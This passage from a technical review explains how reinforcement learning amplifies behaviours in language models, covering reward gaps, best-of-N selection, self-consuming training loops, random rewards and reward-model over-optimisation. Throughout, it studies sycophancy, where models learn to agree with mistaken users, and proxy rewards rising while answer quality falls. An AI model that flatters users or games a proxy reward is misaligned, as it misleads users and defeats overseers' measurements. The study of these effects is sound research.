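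Under a strong tilt, the reward gap can wrongly predict whether a behaviour becomes more or less common, because the exponential gives so much weight to a few very high scores. Shapira and colleagues prove this with an example like this one. Suppose 25% of answers contain a gremlin and score 1. Of the plain answers, 99% score 0, and 1% identify the real fault in the laptop and score 5. The average plain answer scores 0.05, so gremlins have a positive reward gap of 0.95. At a tilt strength of 0.5, the gremlin rate rises to 33%. At a strength of 1 it is only 27%, and at 2 it is about 1%, because the answers that score 5 now make up almost all of the output.

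The reversal can also work in the habit's favour: a few exceptional gremlin answers can spread it even if the typical gremlin answer scores below average. And no single answer has to be exceptional. If rewards within each group follow a normal distribution, the log-odds of a gremlin change by

$$sD + \tfrac{1}{2}s^2\left(\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_0^2\right)$$

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the rewards for gremlin and plain answers. With *s* = 10, the gap of 0.04 contributes 0.4. If the standard deviations are 0.20 and 0.15, the difference in spread contributes about 0.9, more than twice as much. A measured reward gap is therefore a reliable guide to light training, but for heavy training a developer would need the whole distribution of scores.

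### How human comparisons produce the gap

The tilt amplifies differences in reward but doesn't create them. When a reward model supplies the scores, those differences come from the comparisons people made. Shapira and colleagues show that the reward gap depends only on mixed pairs, in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other doesn't. Their measure of labeller bias is the average over all mixed pairs of the log-odds, log(*P*/(1 − *P*)), where *P* is the probability that people prefer the answer with the behaviour.

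This average equals the reward gap if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, which converts reward differences into preference probabilities. So in the laptop example, with a penalty coefficient of 0.01, a preference of 51 to 49 can raise the gremlin habit from 25% to 95% of answers.

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a negative reward gap. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward gap is negative and a very weak tilt would reduce agreement. If all corrections score the same, a tilt strength above about 0.1 would increase agreement, because a stronger tilt gives the few terrible answers less weight. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap can be negative however high the average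 win rate is, although at high win rates the few answers that lose must lose almost every time.

The equality also fails when people's choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the labeller bias is +0.32 but the learned gap is −0.07. For such cases they prove a weaker guarantee, that the gap is at least the bias minus an error term. If all the preference probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions are off by one percentage point on average, the error term can be as large as 0.11. The guarantee can therefore establish the effect of a strong bias, but not of one as small as 0.04.

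Both results assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can represent any scores. With finite data, the reward model also makes errors that don't come from labeller bias, and a strong tilt amplifies those too.

Labellers may prefer agreement to accuracy because they find agreement more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, and that using separate labellers would therefore produce less sycophantic models. If labellers reward agreement with opposite opinions on the same topic, the reward model can learn to favour agreement itself rather than one side of the debate. Shapira and colleagues also derived a penalty on agreement that would cancel the drift, and measured reward gaps in public reward models, which the next section describes.

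### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can use a reward model without training the policy at all. In best-of-*N* sampling, a program draws *N* answers from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove that the behaviour rate then changes by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

where *U* is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than the given one. Unlike the exponential formula, this describes the procedure exactly, apart from ties, rather than an optimum that training approaches.

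Best-of-*N* selection depends only on how the answers rank. If every gremlin answer scores higher than every plain one, best-of-8 returns a gremlin answer whenever the eight include at least one. A habit found in 1% of the model's answers then appears in 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%, of the returned answers, whether the score gap is 0.04 or 4. No answer's probability can rise more than *N*-fold, so the sample size limits the amplification in a single round. Repeated rounds can exceed that limit if developers fine-tune the model on the winners each time, because the next *N* answers come from a model in which gremlins are already more common.

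### When the result becomes the next reference

Suppose a habit appears in 1% of the reference model's answers and *sD* = 1, for example because the gap and the penalty coefficient are both 0.04. One run to the optimum multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, and raises the rate to 2.7%. More training with the same reference model changes nothing, because the policy is already at the optimum.

If the developers make the trained model the new reference, the next round multiplies the odds by e again. After five such rounds, the habit appears in 60% of answers, although no round had a stronger reward or a weaker penalty than the first. In general, *t* rounds at tilt strength *s* produce the same distribution as one round at tilt strength *ts*. The penalty in each round limits how far the policy moves from the latest reference model, but it no longer limits the distance from the original one.

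This equivalence means that repeated light training can produce the same reversals as one heavy run. In the example with the rare excellent answers, four successive rounds at a tilt strength of 0.5 would take the gremlin rate from 25% to 33%, 27%, 7% and then 1%. The reward gap in the original model correctly predicts only the first of these changes, so a developer would have to measure the gap again on each new reference model.

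The same calculation works for intensity. Suppose a scale measures how strange an answer is, the answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and each extra point of strangeness adds *k* to the reward. Multiplying the normal curve by e^(*skx*) gives another normal curve with the same variance and the mean

$$\mu' = \mu + s\,k\,\sigma^2$$

If the new model becomes the next reference, the mean moves by the same distance again. A behaviour's rate rises more slowly as it approaches 100%, but the mean strangeness has no upper limit and keeps rising as long as the answers still vary.

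The table compares the two cases. In the strangeness columns, the mean starts at 0 and the standard deviation at 1, and each round moves the mean by 0.5. The last column counts answers with a strangeness above 3.

| Rounds | Habit rate, same reference | Habit rate, new reference each round | Mean strangeness, new reference each round | Answers above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0 | 0.1% |
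| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 6.9% | 1.0 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 16.9% | 1.5 | 6.7% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 35.5% | 2.0 | 15.9% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 60.0% | 2.5 | 30.9% |

The share of answers above 3 rises much like the rate of a spreading habit, even though only the intensity has changed.

The steady movement depends on the shape of the reward. If the score peaks at a level of strangeness *a* and falls off with the square of the distance from it, each round moves the mean towards *a* and reduces the variance. With suitable units, after *t* rounds both the variance and the mean's distance from *a* are 1/(1 + *t*) of their original size, so the answers become more uniform and stop drifting.

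The normal curve also has an endless tail, which real models don't have. After ten rounds in the example, the average answer would be so extreme that only one in 3.5 million of the original answers would match it, and the original model might be unable to write anything like it. Growth can therefore continue forever only if each new model produces answers outside the old one's range, which the formula assumes but includes no mechanism for.

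### Models retrained on their own selected outputs

Developers can also run repeated rounds without reinforcement learning, by letting people choose among a model's outputs and training the next model on the choices. For example, the image generator Midjourney shows four pictures for each request, and the public dataset JourneyDB contains the pictures that users picked for enlargement. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse this loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In each round, the model generates *K* candidates, a person picks one with probability proportional to e^*r*, and the next model learns to reproduce the distribution of the picked outputs.

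As *K* grows without limit, one round multiplies each output's probability by e^*r* and rescales. This is the exponential tilt with *s* = 1, so *t* rounds of selection give the same distribution as one KL-penalised run with a penalty coefficient of 1/*t*. The training program receives only the outputs that people kept, not their rewards. A small *K* weakens the effect. If outputs showing a behaviour have a reward 1 higher than the rest, picking from four candidates raises the behaviour's frequency from 1% to 1.9% in one round, compared with 2.7% for unlimited candidates.

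Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^*r* rises in every round by an amount at least proportional to the variance of e^*r*. The average approaches its maximum, and the variance goes to zero. If the first model gives a nonzero probability to the outputs with the highest reward, the process converges to the first model's distribution restricted to those outputs. Their probabilities keep the same proportions to one another, and the probability of all other outputs goes to zero.

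The proof assumes a reward with an upper limit, a model that can fit any distribution exactly, unlimited data and the same reward in every round. In the example of steadily increasing strangeness, the reward has no upper limit, so there is no final distribution.

Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theory with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an aeroplane, the model was generating almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds. In another test, they rewarded the classifier's confidence in any class. The classes still became more unequal in number, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. This is the gremlin problem in images, since the reward wasn't designed to favour any class. These experiments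 don't show how fast the same would happen to a language model.

### Mixing in fresh data

Developers can slow the loop by training each new model partly on data from a fixed source, such as human writing or the original model. If α is the share of this fresh data, the new distribution is

$$p_{t+1} = \alpha\, p_{\mathrm{ref}} + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\mathrm{selected}}$$

In this setting, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^*r* still ends up above its starting value. They also bound the distance from the reference distribution when α is greater than (*K* − 1)/*K*, but they don't prove that the process converges. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves that it does under the same condition, even if the people choosing differ randomly in their tastes. The condition is demanding, because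 with four candidates per choice, more than 75% of the data must be fresh. It is not known whether the loop always converges with less fresh data.

For unlimited candidates, Zhao and colleagues derive the final distribution as a formula:

$$p_*(x) = \frac{\alpha\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}{1 - (1-\alpha)\,e^{r(x)}/c}$$

The constant *c* is the average of e^*r* in the final distribution. The formula holds for any positive α if the most highly rewarded outputs start with nonzero probability. For a habit that starts at 1% and has a gap of 1, the formula gives a final rate of 84% with 10% fresh data, 23% with 50%, and 2.2% with 75%.

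While the habit is rare, each round multiplies its frequency by e^*D* through selection and by 1 − α through dilution. The habit can spread widely only if the product exceeds 1, which requires α to be below 1 − e^(−*D*). For a gap of 1, this threshold is 63%, which explains the large drop between 50% and 75%. For a gap of 0.04, it is about 4%, so a modest amount of fresh data can hold back a weakly favoured habit. With four candidates and a gap of 1, the threshold is about 47%, well below the 75% required for the convergence proof.

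These figures assume that the fresh data contains the habit at its original rate of 1%. Data from the web or from a recent model may already contain more of it, in which case the fresh data would pull the model back to a higher rate.

### When the reward changes between rounds

The repeated-round calculations use the same reward gap in every round. If the gap varies, each round adds its own value of *sD* to the log-odds. Twenty-five rounds that each add 0.2 raise a habit's rate from 1% to 60%. If the sign of each change is random, the same 25 rounds typically shift the log-odds by only about 1. Retraining the reward model between rounds can therefore average out its accidental errors, but not a bias that each new group of labellers shares. Labellers may also tire of a habit as it spreads. The drift would then stop when the habit became common enough to bring the gap to zero, if the developers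 collected new comparisons often enough to capture the change.

Without fresh data, even a tiny lasting change in the reward can completely change the final result. If gremlin and plain answers earn the same reward, selection doesn't change their proportions, but with even the smallest permanent bonus, gremlin answers eventually replace all the plain ones. Zhao and colleagues prove this instability in general. They also show that, under their conditions, fresh data removes it, so small changes in the reward cause only small changes in the outcome.

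Selectors may also disagree within a round. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, study a loop in which some selectors follow a different reward, which can change from round to round. If the exponentials of the two rewards have a positive covariance under the current model, the original reward still rises. If the covariance is negative, the rise is no longer guaranteed, and adding real data doesn't necessarily restore the guarantee. The original reward may still rise, because the selectors who follow it push it up, and their effect can outweigh that of the others.

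Disagreement between rewards can also preserve variety. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* models a process in which each selection uses one of two rewards, chosen at random. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) prove that both kinds of favoured output survive if the rewards favour clearly different outputs, each reward is used in a large enough share of selections, and outputs that neither reward favours become rarer in every round.

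Suppose a share *q* of selectors prefer gremlins by a gap of *d*, and the others prefer plain answers by the same gap. With unlimited candidates, setting the change per round to zero gives a final gremlin rate of

$$p_* = \frac{q\,(e^d + 1) - 1}{e^d - 1}$$

With *d* = 1 and selectors evenly split, half the answers contain gremlins. If only 30% of selectors like gremlins, 7% of answers contain them, and if fewer than about 27% do, gremlins disappear. When preferences are stronger, more of what the minority likes survives. With *d* = 3, gremlins remain in 28% of answers when 30% of selectors like them.

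Experiments by Falahati and colleagues with CIFAR-10 images fit this pattern. An even split between two preferences kept a broad mix of classes, but a 30–70 split left the mix almost as narrow as a single preference did. They also retrained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on outputs that selectors chose for being close to one of two target lengths. The lengths stayed more varied when the targets were further apart. The measure they used, entropy, rises with any kind of variety, so it can't distinguish two separate groups of lengths from a wider spread.

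This protection depends on the developer selecting for each preference separately. If the developer first averages the two preferences into one score, a 30–70 split with *d* = 1 gives gremlins a gap of −0.4 in every round, and they disappear.

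## Controlled experiments that follow a behaviour through training

Experimenters can test the theory by fixing the reward and counting how often a behaviour occurs before and after training. In some experiments the reward favours the behaviour, and in others the scoring does not take it into account. Some experiments even assign rewards at random, and some models still improve.

### Rewards that favour the behaviour

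Factual questions make sycophancy easy to study, because the experimenter knows when agreeing with the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues took questions from SycophancyEval, a dataset that adds pressure from the user to each question. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer and admits to being unsure. In others the user rejects the model's first answer and asks if it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. Public reward models then scored all 128 responses.

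On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, responses that agreed with the user had a higher average score than responses that corrected the user. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when the user suggested one. Three reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters gave similar figures, so a larger reward model did not by itself remove the bias. Because corrections scored higher on the remaining prompts, the share alone doesn't show whether training would increase agreement overall.

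Shapira and colleagues then sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-*N* selection to a different model, an SFT version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. As *N* grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement had scored better, and less often on the other prompts. Some match was likely because the same reward model measured the gaps and selected the answers. But the gaps came from answers that another model wrote on instruction, and they still predicted the choice among the Llama model's ordinary answers.

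Shapira and colleagues examined the effect of training itself by comparing the SFT model with a public PPO-trained version of it. The PPO version gave in to mistaken users more often. This fits the theory, but the comparison covers only the model before and after PPO, and the training changed much else about it.

Style may explain part of the measured gap. A model instructed to support the user probably writes more warmly and confidently, and a reward model might score that tone higher whether or not the answer is right. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this problem and did not control for length or sentiment. They cite an earlier study of human choices between responses, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found that responses matching the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred even after controlling for truthfulness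 and other qualities.

Answer length is easier to measure than agreement, and it can account for much of an apparent improvement. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that reward models for helpfulness gave longer answers higher scores, and that much of the increase in reward during RLHF came from longer answers. When they used length alone as the reward, training still reproduced most of the usual improvement in their evaluations, which presumably also favoured long answers.

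A program that checks correctness doesn't reward length, but answers can still grow longer during training. The original form of GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each response, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that this averaging artificially lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. The bias comes from the update rule, so a developer who only compared the scorer's rewards for long and short answers would miss it.

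### Rewards that ignore the behaviour

A scorer that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem gives no credit for the format of the solution. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) studied how training with such a reward affects the formats a model uses. The developers of most models don't publish their training data, so the researchers trained their own models from scratch, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The training data combined mathematical text with up to three collections of worked solutions. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written as program code, each in its own recognisable style, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are written in prose.

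The researchers then ran PPO on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and tracked how many test answers used each format. A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three collections switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format within one pass through the problems. Its accuracy rose fastest during the switch. Every mixture of training data they tried led to one dominant format.

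In most runs, the winning format was the one with the highest initial accuracy, and therefore the highest average reward, as the theory predicts. A less common format could win. One run started with 62% of answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, and TinyGSM took over. The growth equation allows this. If the other 10% of answers were always wrong, the ratio between the two formats would shift towards TinyGSM from the first update as long as TinyGSM answers were correct at least about 9% more often, in relative terms, than OpenMathInstruct1 answers.

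Two other runs are harder to explain. In one, the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the training data. The formats began with similar shares and TinyGSM was again more accurate, but OpenMathInstruct1 became the dominant format and overall accuracy dropped. In the other, the larger model, trained on all three collections, shifted to prose, even though prose was its rarest format at the start and less accurate than TinyGSM.

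With fixed rewards, the growth equation can't produce that last result, because a format rarer and less accurate than TinyGSM should become even less common relative to it. But accuracy within each format also changes during training. If the larger model improved faster at prose than at code, prose could have become the better-rewarded format partway through the run. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues likewise suspect that the larger model had more capacity to solve problems in prose.

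The choice between single and double quotation marks is closer to a choice between equally rewarded options. TinyGSM solutions are short programs, many of which open with a note in quotation marks that repeats the question. A small model whose training data contained only TinyGSM used both styles at first, then settled on one during PPO. The program gives the same answer either way, so the choice should not affect the reward. This result fits the prediction that the more common of two equally rewarded options becomes even more common, but chance in the early samples could also have determined which style prevailed.

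*Echo Chamber* also compared training methods that differ in how directly they feed a model's output back into it. With GRPO, which samples from the changing policy, one format took over as it did with PPO, though accuracy often collapsed briefly along the way. The researchers also tried expert iteration, in which they drew 64 answers per problem, kept the correct ones, removed duplicates and ran SFT on the rest. Later rounds drew answers from the latest model but restarted the fine-tuning from the original one. The mix of formats then shifted only mildly. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues think the restarts were the likely reason. If so, the result supports the feedback-loop explanation, because each restart discards the accumulated changes to the weights. Removing duplicates may also have weakened the effect by reducing a common format's numerical advantage.

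Barzdukas and colleagues controlled the competing behaviours more tightly by building them into the model. They used SFT to teach Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to answer multiple-choice science questions in one of two roles. Each question was labelled A or B. "Alice" answered A questions correctly and refused B questions, and "Bob" did the reverse. Each response opened with the role's name. After training on 1,500 examples, the model used each name about half the time.

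Reinforcement learning then used only A questions and rewarded only correct answers. Although neither name earned any reward, "Alice" rose from about 50% of responses to nearly 100%. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero. The questions in the two sets were identical apart from the label, so accuracy on B questions fell because the model had stopped answering as Bob, not because it had lost the relevant knowledge.

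If Alice's share doubled, accuracy on A questions should have doubled too. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to how they measured accuracy. In those tests the model always chose its most likely next token, so a name with a 51% chance of coming next would appear every time. With random sampling, accuracy rose from 30% to 60% in preliminary tests. Always choosing the most likely token can mislead anyone who measures a model's habits in the same way.

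Like the gremlin in the laptop answers, the name spread because it appeared in responses that scored well for something else. But the reward gap here was close to the maximum, since Bob refused the A questions and earned nothing. The pattern held in models from other developers, in a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, and when the trait was the language of the reasoning, English or Chinese, instead of a name. The experiments give strong evidence that training can spread a trait that isn't scored, but they don't show what a reward gap of 0.04 would do. They also don't test equally rewarded behaviours, because Alice and Bob never earned the same reward.

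### Random rewards

If rewards are random, every behaviour receives the same reward on average, and the exact growth equation predicts no change. Yet in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with randomly assigned rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

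At the same time, the share of answers in which the model reasoned by writing program code rose from 65% to over 90%, although nothing ever ran the code. Shao and colleagues propose that training strengthened this existing habit and that the habit helped the model solve problems. Rewards of this kind often failed to help other models, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2. The researchers attribute this to differences in the habits the models had before training.

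Slides on the work, also titled *Spurious Rewards* (2025), report that meaningless filler text in the prompt raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 19.4% without any training. Much of the gain from random rewards may therefore come from triggering an ability the model already had but didn't always use.

According to the slides, random rewards do not make a habit grow just because it is common. GRPO subtracts the group average from each reward, so a habit found in 65% of answers receives 65% of the penalties as well as 65% of the rewards, and the two cancel on average.

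Chance can still change a habit's frequency a lot in a single run, but it doesn't favour common habits. With random rewards, the log-odds of a habit are as likely to rise as to fall by a given amount. Starting from 65%, a rise of 1 in the log-odds gives 83% and a fall of 1 gives 41%, which average 62%. If a common habit grows in run after run, something other than chance must be causing the increase.

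### How clipping might favour existing habits

Shao and colleagues blame clipping, the rule that stops an update from changing a token's probability once it has moved by a set proportion. With a limit of 20%, their explanation works like this:

1. The rewards are random, so without clipping the pushes up and down on any token cancel on average.
2. Suppose the model gave a token a probability of 0.85 when it sampled it. The upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so clipping never stops this token from rising.
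3. The lower limit is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The token can reach this limit, so clipping can stop it from falling.
4. A token with a probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.024 and 0.016, so clipping can stop it in both directions.
5. For the likely token the pushes no longer cancel, and on average its probability rises. The tokens that make up a model's habits tend to be likely ones, so the habits grow.

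The researchers tested this by removing clipping in several ways. According to the slides, the results became more erratic and improved little or not at all on average.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping causes the gains in accuracy. They derive an upper bound on its effect under random rewards and argue that the effect is too small to teach the model anything. The bound alone is weak evidence, because it grows with the inverse of the smallest probability the model gives any token, and that inverse is enormous for a real vocabulary. But their experiments on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters led them to the same conclusion. They also found gains in Llama and QwQ models, although such gains had seemed limited to Qwen-Math. Llama is the more independent case, because QwQ and Qwen-Math come from the same developer.

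The disagreement about the growth of habits is smaller than it seems. Chen and colleagues also find that clipping under random rewards makes a model's output more predictable, but they deny that a more predictable model is necessarily more accurate. Clipping could therefore strengthen a habit such as writing code even if something else caused most of the improvement on MATH-500.

Their own explanation is that a strong model gives few wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce, so these rewards do less damage and are more likely to leave an improvement. This explains why stronger models suffer less, but doesn't fully explain where the improvement comes from. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards brought no consistent gain and sometimes made reasoning worse.

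### Leaked test questions and the starting model

The high scores could also come from memorization. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes a test that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the remaining text of 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that many of the problems were in Qwen's training data.

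The test comes from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which also compared several faulty rewards, including random rewards, inverted rewards given only for wrong answers, and rewards for matching the model's most common wrong answer. On a new benchmark that couldn't have leaked, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

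*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the change to particular layers, which it argues cause a switch from reasoning to memory. But its tests count every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes much of what the other side disputes.

Leaked questions can explain why the scores rose, but not why a random reward made the model write more code. The two explanations can also both be true, because a memorised solution is a response the model is already likely to give, and training could strengthen that habit too.

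Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, directly tested how much the starting model matters. They used two checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. The first came from the end of the general stage, which used mostly web text. The second came from early in the next stage, when the developers had switched to selected, more task-focused data. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers to synthetic arithmetic problems, and the researchers assigned random rewards to the answers. They then trained each checkpoint on each set. The table gives the results over 16 runs for each combination.

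| Source of the answers | Checkpoint in training | Starting accuracy | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same answers and rewards. Both checkpoints had the same number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward, so that number can't explain the difference. Memorised test questions are also an unlikely explanation when the problems are synthetic. Mao and colleagues conclude that the later checkpoint had abilities it didn't yet use reliably, and that random updates could bring them out.

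Luck played a large part too. The 16 runs in the second row gained 4.5 points on average, or 72 in total, and the best run accounted for 66.5 of those. The other 15 gained less than half a point each on average. The 80% accuracy is therefore a rare result of training with a random reward, and poor evidence of its usual effect.

Because the answers were fixed, neither checkpoint generated new training samples during a run. These gains therefore can't have come from a feedback loop in which the model produces a behaviour more often and so trains on more samples of it. Such a loop could still enlarge the gains in ordinary training.

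In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens. A slightly later checkpoint started at 20.5% accuracy on real test questions. When the training prompts kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. When the prompts contained only random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Even without a problem to solve, the instruction elicited mathematical habits that training could then strengthen.

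*Checking the Checkers* considers the dispute unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The competing explanations all rely on something the model had before the run (a habit, a memorised solution or a skill it rarely used), rather than on knowledge gained from the random reward itself.

### Loss of variety

Researchers often measure the variety of a model's output by its entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many responses and low when a few responses take most of it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy fell sharply early in training while accuracy rose. They also derived an approximation for the change in one update:

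$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(y \mid x),\, A(x,y)\big)$$

Here *H* is the entropy and η is the size of the update. If likely answers tend to have positive advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls, whereas entropy rises if unlikely answers do better.

A spreading habit can increase variety before it reduces it. If 25% of otherwise identical answers mention gremlins, the entropy is 0.56 nats. It rises to 0.69 when 50% mention them, then falls to 0.20 at 95%. A developer who watched only for falling entropy would miss the habit's spread until it passed 50%.

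The formula predicts no change for random rewards, since the advantages are unrelated to how likely an answer is. Chen and colleagues did observe a change, and they point out that the formula leaves out clipping and smaller, higher-order effects.

Tomihari also found that entropy fell as reinforcement learning progressed from an SFT model, and that the last layer changed fastest. Tomihari attributes the fall in entropy to the spill-over between prompts, which strengthens what the model was already inclined to write. This explanation applies to responses with a positive reward, but GRPO also makes the below-average responses in each group less likely. The total effect therefore depends on whether likely answers earn higher rewards than unlikely ones.

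*Echo Chamber* shows that a loss of variety can reduce the share of problems a model solves over repeated attempts. The researchers gave the model 64 attempts at each problem. After training, its most frequent answer was correct about 5% more often, but the share of problems it solved at least once had declined towards the end of the run. When they raised the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01, some prose answers survived alongside the dominant code format. The share of problems solved at least once then held steady, and accuracy on a single attempt was about the same as under the weaker penalty.

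Lower variety also makes it harder for a declining format to recover. The format appears in fewer groups of rollouts, so it has fewer chances to earn a reward, even on problems where it works better. The theory describes this feedback, but falling entropy alone doesn't prove that it happened, because SFT on a narrow set of examples can also reduce variety.

### Comparison with the theory

The prediction that the reward gap determines the direction of change held in the clearest training experiments. Alice replaced Bob in models with up to 27 billion parameters, though the reward gap was unusually large. For agreement with users, where the gaps came from real reward models, Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction prompt by prompt only with best-of-*N* selection, an incomplete substitute for training because it ignores how far apart the scores are.

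The simplest version of the theory assumes that each behaviour's reward stays constant. That assumption failed in the larger *Echo Chamber* model, where the rarest format became dominant even though it started with lower accuracy than TinyGSM. Predicting this outcome would have required measuring each format's accuracy again during the run.

A stronger KL penalty preserved more variety, as expected, but nobody checked the size of the effect against the formula. If two formats start out equally common and differ in accuracy by 5 percentage points, a KL coefficient of 0.01 should lead to a ratio of about 148 to 1 in favour of the more accurate format. If prose answers were more common than that, either their disadvantage was smaller or the run stopped before reaching the optimum.

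The theory only partly explains the effects of random rewards. Chance explains why a few OLMo runs improved so much while most barely moved, but it doesn't explain steady growth of one habit. Clipping, which the growth equation leaves out, is a plausible cause of that growth.

The prediction with the least evidence is that the more common of two equally rewarded behaviours becomes even more common. The closest test so far is the experiment on quotation marks in a model with 150 million parameters, and chance could have decided its result. These experiments also don't test the growth equation's prediction of a long wait before a very rare habit grows quickly. Alice started at about 50% and the code habit in Qwen at 65%, where growth should already be fast.

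## Experiments on reward-model over-optimisation

Reward-model over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the reward model's score still rises but the answers get worse. To detect it, researchers need two scores for each answer: the proxy reward, which training maximises, and the gold reward, a better measure of quality that takes more resources to obtain. Most of the experiments in this section compare the two scores as the policy moves away from its starting point, whereas those in the previous section counted behaviours.

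### A reward model in place of people

Paying people to judge enough answers at every stage of training would be very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the people with a large reward model:

1. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the gold reward.
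2. A policy wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. This gave 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which they held back for testing.
3. They trained proxy reward models on the comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-*N* selection or by PPO, and scored the results with both models.

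One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy reward model rated "A sponge" the best of ten answers and a sentence about a tornado the best of 100. Between the two answers, the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 and the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Single prompts are noisy, but the gold score averaged over many prompts rose, peaked and then declined in a regular pattern.

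### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues described the gold score with two formulas. They measured how far the policy had moved by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The starting policy's score counts as zero. The coefficient α describes the early gain and β the later loss, and both differ between the two methods. The score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) for best-of-*N* and at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

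If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-*N*, the gold score peaks at *d* = 2, a KL divergence of 4, where it has risen by 1. Best-of-*N* selection has a KL divergence of log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, so this peak corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. If α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at *d* = e², or about 7.4, a KL divergence of about 55, where it has risen by about 1.5. The gain shrinks to 1.0 at a divergence of 200 and to zero at about 400.

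The coefficients in this example are invented, but they reproduce two of the measured differences. Reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-*N*, and it needed a much larger KL divergence both to improve the score and to damage it. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimised.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*N* formula when they had data only up to *N* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *N* = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is less satisfactory near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

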